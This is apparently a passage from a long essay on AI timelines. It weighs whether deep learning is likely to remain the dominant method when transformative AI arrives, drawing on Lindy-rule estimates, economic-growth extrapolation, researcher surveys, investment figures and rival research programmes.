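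A version of claim (b) avoids circularity by taking the arrival date of transformative AI from method-neutral evidence and the chance that deep learning lasts until then from the Lindy rule. With deep learning dated from 2010, the chance that nothing has replaced it is 16/20, or 0.8, if transformative AI arrives in 2030, 0.5 if it arrives in 2042, and 0.32 if it arrives in 2060. So if method-neutral evidence moved someone's expected date from 2060 to 2030, they would have good reason to become much more confident that deep learning will persist.

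The existing evidence that assumes no particular method doesn't support short timelines. Davidson's yearly trials, updated to the end of 2025, put the median date for AGI 368 years away. Averaging the Lindy rule over all his possible dates gives deep learning only about a 0.10 chance of still being unreplaced when AGI arrives, because most of those dates are so distant. A timeline of the same shape would need a median of about nine years to bring that chance close to the 0.6 used in earlier examples. Someone can hold such a timeline for other reasons, but yearly trials don't support it.

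The amounts also depend on choices that the evidence doesn't settle. The table gives the chance that nothing has replaced deep learning by each of three arrival dates.

| Assumption about deep learning's lifespan | 2030 | 2042 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy rule, dated from 2010 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Lindy rule, dated from 1967 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Average remaining life equals age, dated from 2010 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
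| First guess of a ten-year median, updated on survival since 2010 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Constant, known risk with a ten-year median | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The 1967 date is defensible because today's networks descend from the first ones with several layers, but for most of the time since then deep learning was not the leading method in any area. A start date around 2010 or 2012 is better for estimating how long a method stays dominant. Any such date is somewhat biased, because people chose it after they knew that the method had succeeded.

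The last two rows deal with ignorance. In his Astral Codex Ten post on S-curves, Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance", and says that understanding the process is a better guide. In his example, a passer-by who reads that a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, and knows nothing else about geysers, should guess that it will erupt again in about ten minutes. Davidson points out that the rule fails for a month-old building, which nobody should expect to come down in another month, because most buildings last much longer.

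We aren't wholly ignorant about AI methods either. If a different technique led the field in nearly every decade before deep learning, ten years seems a reasonable first guess for a method's median life. Using one virtual success, deep learning's sixteen years of survival then raise its median remaining life to 26 years. But if someone concludes from the same history that every method runs the same known risk of being replaced, those sixteen years don't change the estimate, and the median remaining life is still ten years. The history is too short for us to choose between these readings.

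The values in every row still fall from left to right, so an earlier date makes persistence more likely whichever row is correct. This holds only if arrival and replacement are independent, and they probably aren't.

A new method might cause transformative AI to arrive. By 2030 the Lindy rule gives a 0.2 chance that something has replaced deep learning. If a replacement makes arrival by then four times as likely as it would otherwise be, the chance that deep learning was responsible for an arrival by 2030 falls from 0.8 to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 4), or 0.5. If the new method needs years of development and makes arrival only a quarter as likely, the chance rises to 0.94 instead. The forecast of the date doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, so this version of the inference again depends on how likely early arrival is without deep learning.

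A less obvious connection is that the researchers who might build AGI might also invent deep learning's successor. If twice as many people work on AI and research goes twice as fast, both AGI and the successor come sooner. Suppose research that would have taken 16 years now takes eight. If AGI arrives at the end of those eight years, the chance that deep learning has survived is still 0.5, not the 0.67 that the Lindy rule gives for eight calendar years.

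This removes much of the support that Davidson's evidence could give to the persistence of deep learning. His estimate doubles from 4% to 8% when he counts researchers, because the field is growing fast, and Alexander expects new methods sooner for the same reason. An early date for AGI supports persistence only if it is based on the belief that AGI needs little further research. Treating each year as a trial allows for that possibility but gives no particular reason to believe it.

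### Extrapolating the world economy

The history of economic growth gives another date that assumes no AI method. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Over that period the economy grew faster than exponentially, on average taking less time to double as it became larger.

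Roodman explains this with an example. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times as much to reinvest, the next generation triples each input, and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth keeps speeding up because richer societies can pay for more new ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once.

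A curve of this kind reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman added random shocks to the model and ran it forward from 2019. Half of the simulated economies had reached infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. He takes the result to mean that the model stops being accurate before output becomes infinite, and that if the long-run pattern continues, some kind of economic explosion will follow, most plausibly through AI.

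In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for population and got an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

Even taken at face value, Roodman's date does little to support claim (b). It is 21 years from 2026, and the Lindy rule gives deep learning a 0.43 chance of lasting until then. The date is probably also too early. Roodman found that growth since 1990 had been slower than his model predicts from earlier history. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of his, points out that the model predicts 7% growth in 2020 even after accounting for the 2019 data. World growth had been averaging about 3.5%, and growth in the richest economies about 2%. The original model gives an even chance of 30% annual growth by 2043. Starting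 it from 3.5% growth moves that date to about 2075, and starting it from 2% moves it to 2110 or later. The Lindy rule gives deep learning a 0.25 chance of lasting until 2075 and a 0.16 chance of lasting until 2110.

The colleague traces the error to population. For most of history, more output meant more food and therefore more people, who had more ideas. Since about 1880, families in richer countries have had fewer children instead. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this change to explain why output per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, although world growth had accelerated over the previous ten thousand.

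Advanced AI could restore the old feedback, because a richer world could build more AI systems and those systems could produce more ideas. Roodman's model is therefore useful for thinking about what might follow transformative AI, but it is a poor way to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, because it assumes the feedback is already operating.

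## Expert surveys, investment and rival research programmes

Neither counting years of failure nor extrapolating economic growth gives a short AI timeline. Many researchers and investors still expect one, and they may know things that the public trends don't show. If so, their opinions and investments could be separate evidence. But if they are relying only on the same public trends, citing them alongside those trends counts the same evidence twice.

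### The newest surveys

AI Impacts, the group behind the airspeed study, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group invited people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the group analysed 1,580 answers. It asked respondents for the year in which the chance of "high-level machine intelligence" reaches 50%.

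The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a survey from April and May 2026. The institute regularly questions a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events).

| Respondents | Asked in | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts: AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
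| AI Impacts: AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2047, if before 2100 |

The first two dates are 56 years apart, and AI Impacts isn't sure why. They should be close together, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could take over every occupation. Since a change of wording moves the answer by half a century, a five-year shift between rounds means little.

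Under the institute's strict definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the forecast dates apply only if that happens. On that condition, the experts give a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Their overall chance is therefore roughly 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and about 40% by 2050, although multiplying medians gives only a crude estimate. Quoting 2050 as the date when the experts give even odds leaves out the condition, much like mistaking P(S|D) for P(S).

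Neither group forecasts short timelines. Even if their answers were independent of deep learning's record, they would provide very little support for claim (b), the argument from short timelines to persistence.

### What the respondents go by

None of these questions mentions a method. AI Impacts' previous round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked researchers to assume only that science continues undisrupted. But the answers seem to reflect progress in deep learning. The median date moved only from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, although the transformer was invented and GPT-3 released in between. It then moved to 2047 in 2023, the year ChatGPT became famous. Most respondents probably learned little that year that newspaper readers didn't, so much of that twelve-year shift looks like a late reaction to publicly visible progress in deep learning.

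The expert panel's reasoning is easier to trace because its members explain their forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. People with high forecasts often cited a statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. A reader who treats the company's claim and the experts' forecast as separate evidence therefore counts part of the claim twice.

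The experts also interpreted the evidence very differently. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

Individual commentators often name the trend they rely on. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and METR's chart is one of his main reasons. Someone who has already extrapolated METR's trend should change their own forecast very little after reading his.

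People inside the leading laboratories are a better source of new information, since they see models before anyone else does. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few of them, because their employers now publish less at the venues it drew on. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had expected too little progress and superforecasters even less, while company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Events that leaders predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

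The institute's own panel made the same mistake. In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

This is a good reason to give company leaders' short-range forecasts more weight than their incentives would suggest, and perhaps to move the experts' dates forward. But the leaders were right about how fast deep learning would improve over a year and a half, which raises P(S|D) but, like the new points on METR's chart, is only weak evidence that deep learning will persist.

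### Asking about methods instead

A date combines several beliefs that a survey can't separate afterwards. The person in the earlier worked example gave persistence a probability of 0.6 and early arrival 0.34. Another respondent might give persistence 0.9, with a chance of early arrival of 0.35 if deep learning persists and 0.25 if it doesn't. A third might give persistence 0.2, with chances of 0.5 and 0.3. All three would report a 34% chance of transformative AI within ten years. Their disagreement about whether deep learning will persist would show up only if the survey also asked about methods.

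The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, conducted a survey for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, so most respondents to this survey, too, were from outside the leading laboratories.

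Reports of the result changed its meaning a little. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows "current AI approaches" to language models. TechSpot comes closer, describing the question as one about adding computing power and data to current models. Neither version measures whether researchers expect deep learning to persist. A researcher could answer "unlikely" because they expect AGI to need one more invention on the scale of the transformer, but still be confident that deep learning will persist because they expect that invention to be trained by gradient descent too. Another might doubt persistence but answer "likely", thinking that scaling would get there eventually but that something better will get there first.

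Suppose, using invented figures, that the 76% give scaling alone a 20% chance on average and the others give it 70%. The overall average is then 32%, which leaves 68% for everything else. The survey didn't measure how much of that remainder respondents would assign to new ideas within deep learning. If they would assign two thirds, the probability that deep learning persists is about 77%. If they would assign only one third, it is about 55%.

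There are hints on both sides. Sarma and colleagues describe a broad camp of "paradigm shift advocates" who expect AGI within decades but think scaling is not enough, and say its members mostly disagree about how much must be added to deep learning's foundations. But The Decoder reports that over 60% of the AAAI respondents saw a role for symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and concepts, in any system that approaches human-like reasoning. These respondents may have been thinking of hybrids that combine symbolic methods with deep learning.

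Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a smaller survey, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about both dates and methods in the first nine days of October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were enough and 26% thought they might be.

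Of the 103 respondents, 68 thought AGI was already here or at most five years away and 54 thought it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 held both views. If nobody who believed AGI already existed also thought the breakthrough was still to come, those 19 were among the 45 who expected AGI within the next five years. At least two in five of those 45 therefore were not certain that current methods would be enough, and expected the missing discovery to arrive in time.

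The argument from short timelines depends on the premise that a new method needs many years, and they reject it. The sample is too small to say how common this view is, and the breakthrough they expect could easily be another kind of neural network. Still, they show that someone can forecast a short timeline without being confident in today's methods.

### What investors might know

Investors may also have private information, and they lose money if they are wrong. Sarma and colleagues put AI infrastructure spending by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. That figure is already out of date. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, though not all of it is for AI. By comparison, the most ambitious project of the 1980s boom in rule-based systems, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about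 $500 million over a decade.

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating this money as independent confirmation of short timelines. The biggest investors are often the firms that make the boldest forecasts. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, says he is "70 to 80% there" and expects AGI within a couple of years. A forecast like that helps to raise money, and the money then makes the forecast look credible, so an outsider who cites both as separate evidence counts the same belief twice.

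A company can also have good reason to spend without thinking AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues mention the fear of losing to a competitor. Suppose losing would cost a firm $2 trillion, and spending $100 billion now would prevent the loss if AGI turned out to be close. The spending is worthwhile if the firm thinks there is more than a 5% chance that AGI is close. They also point out that the few companies with this much cash have few other uses for it that are as attractive. Investors can also profit from LLMs that never become AGI, so the spending may show only that they expect the next few years of products to sell.

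Even investors' sincere belief in AGI wouldn't show that they expect today's designs to last. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that there is another architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs. Marcus takes this as a retreat from scaling, and he is probably right. But LSTMs and transformers are both deep learning, so the new architecture could be too.

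### What the money does

Investors' spending affects deep learning's chances, whatever the investors know. Suppose a government had chosen deep learning at random and then spent the same hundreds of billions on it. The choice would be no evidence about the method's prospects, but the data centres, trained engineers and thousands of extra experiments would still make deep learning more likely to get to transformative AI first. If a well-informed investor instead wrote down a private prediction and spent nothing, the prediction would be evidence about deep learning for anyone who later read it, but it would not have helped deep learning succeed.

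Investment is partly evidence that deep learning will persist and partly a cause of its persistence. The money helps deep learning persist even if every investor is copying the others. But Google DeepMind's argument from the paradigm's head start already includes this effect, so it shouldn't count again as evidence from investor confidence.

The causal effect also legitimately connects short forecasts to persistence. If people believe that deep learning will soon produce AGI, they fund it, and the funding makes deep learning more likely to produce AGI before any other approach does. Even a circular forecast can have this effect. But once the money has been spent, anyone can look up the amount, and the forecast that attracted it adds no further evidence.

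Investment in AI doesn't have to stay with LLMs. The laboratories with the most to lose from a successor to LLMs may fund its development themselves. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

### The researchers betting on something else

Some researchers have left large companies to work on what they think LLMs lack. In July 2026 *Transformer* described several of their start-ups. The table also includes Byrnes, who has no company but has the most definite view of how an outsider might succeed.

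| Programme | What it is betting on | Money raised | Still deep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | Models that predict the world in abstract terms and use the predictions to plan | Over $1 billion | Yes |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | Reinforcement learning from experience, without human data | Over $1 billion | Yes |
| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | Models that simulate the world | $1 billion | Yes |
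| Odyssey (Oliver Cameron) | Models that simulate the world | $310 million | Yes |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | An LLM combined with symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million | Partly |
| Steven Byrnes | The undiscovered core of the brain's learning method | None | Probably not |

LeCun objects to the task on which developers train LLMs, because a model that must predict every word or pixel uses resources on details that don't matter. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. A second system would act, observe the consequences and learn from them, and the two systems could help train each other. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had never seen when given a command. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that LeCun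 argued in May 2026 that LLMs aren't intelligent at all, because intelligence means solving new problems without prior training.

It is unclear whether LLMs lack a model of the world. Transformer describes two experiments with opposite results. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. In a more recent study, transformers learned to give nearly flawless driving directions for New York, but the map implied by their internal workings was full of impossible streets.

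LeCun is a doubtful example of someone who expects powerful AI soon. Sarma and colleagues quote him as saying in 2024 that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", and that it could take much longer.

Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind until 2026. His precedent is AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and beat Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs. He hopes a more general system can learn almost anything the same way. But most of life lacks the clear rules and clear winner of chess, so the system will often have trouble working out which of its actions deserved the reward. Transformer gives no date for his success and says Ineffable is unlikely to have a product for a long time.

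World Labs and Odyssey already have working systems, but Cameron calls today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". LLMs took seven years to get from GPT-2 to the systems of 2026, and at that pace world models would reach the equivalent in about 2033. Progress could be faster because the chips already exist, or slower because the videos world models need are much scarcer than text, and start-ups are paying people to record themselves doing laundry with head-mounted cameras.

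Cao objects that an LLM can only recombine what it already contains. He compares it to a net that always has holes, however densely woven, and wants to add a graph of concepts that the system can revise after training. His company says that its platform, asked for a strong, light and flexible sheet, proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and her editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar answer, though they admit they weren't qualified to judge it. Since the platform includes an LLM, its success would be the hard case, in which whether deep learning has persisted depends on the meaning of "mainly".

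Investors have put about $3.3 billion into the five companies, roughly 1% of the older annual figure for the four large firms. Of that money, 99.6% went to companies that train neural networks. If LeCun, Silver or Li succeeded, their systems would displace LLMs, but deep learning would persist. The best-funded work by LLM sceptics therefore bears mainly on P(S|D), the chance of early arrival if deep learning persists, and is little evidence about early arrival without it.

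Byrnes's forecast bears more on that second number. He expects superintelligence 5 to 25 years from 2025, and if it is equally likely to arrive at any point in that range, the chance that it comes within the first ten years is about a quarter. Replacing 0.1 with 0.25 in the worked example lowers the probability of persistence, given an early arrival, from 0.88 to 0.75. Funding levels are weak evidence about whether he is right, because the research he describes would need little money. His highest estimate for the final stage is 30 person-years, which at a generous $1 million each would cost $30 million, and any of the large laboratories could easily afford that.

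### "No rival has comparable results"

The usual reply is that these are hopes, while LLMs already do valuable work. That is fair of the companies above, since none of them has anything that could replace an LLM for most users. LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, joked in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

LLMs have also kept improving. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in November that all the AI Futures forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. The most optimistic forecaster had previously given a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. The change rests largely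 on METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, so this is another conditional forecast about current methods. It is also a bold one, and if it is right, a rival research programme has about a year before such a system arrives.

The lack of results is therefore strong evidence against a rival winning by 2028, but much weaker evidence against one winning by 2036. In 2016, ten years before that survey of start-ups, nobody had published the transformer, and an observer would have found no language models with results comparable to those of leading systems such as AlphaGo.

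People who run the leading laboratories seem to accept that something may be missing from current methods. The Decoder reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is possible within five years. Transformer quotes him putting the chance that "one or two big ideas" remain to be found at about 50%. His colleague Oriol Vinyals says today's models still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. Hassabis evidently thinks five years may be enough to find and use a big idea, though he presumably expects the resulting system to be a trained neural network.

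LLMs might also supply the missing idea themselves. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, told Transformer that a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks LLMs will struggle to get outside their own paradigm. Lifland and colleagues' forecast implies that they could do so within a year or so. In that case, LLMs would invent the next method because deep learning is ahead of its rivals, but the method itself might not be deep learning.
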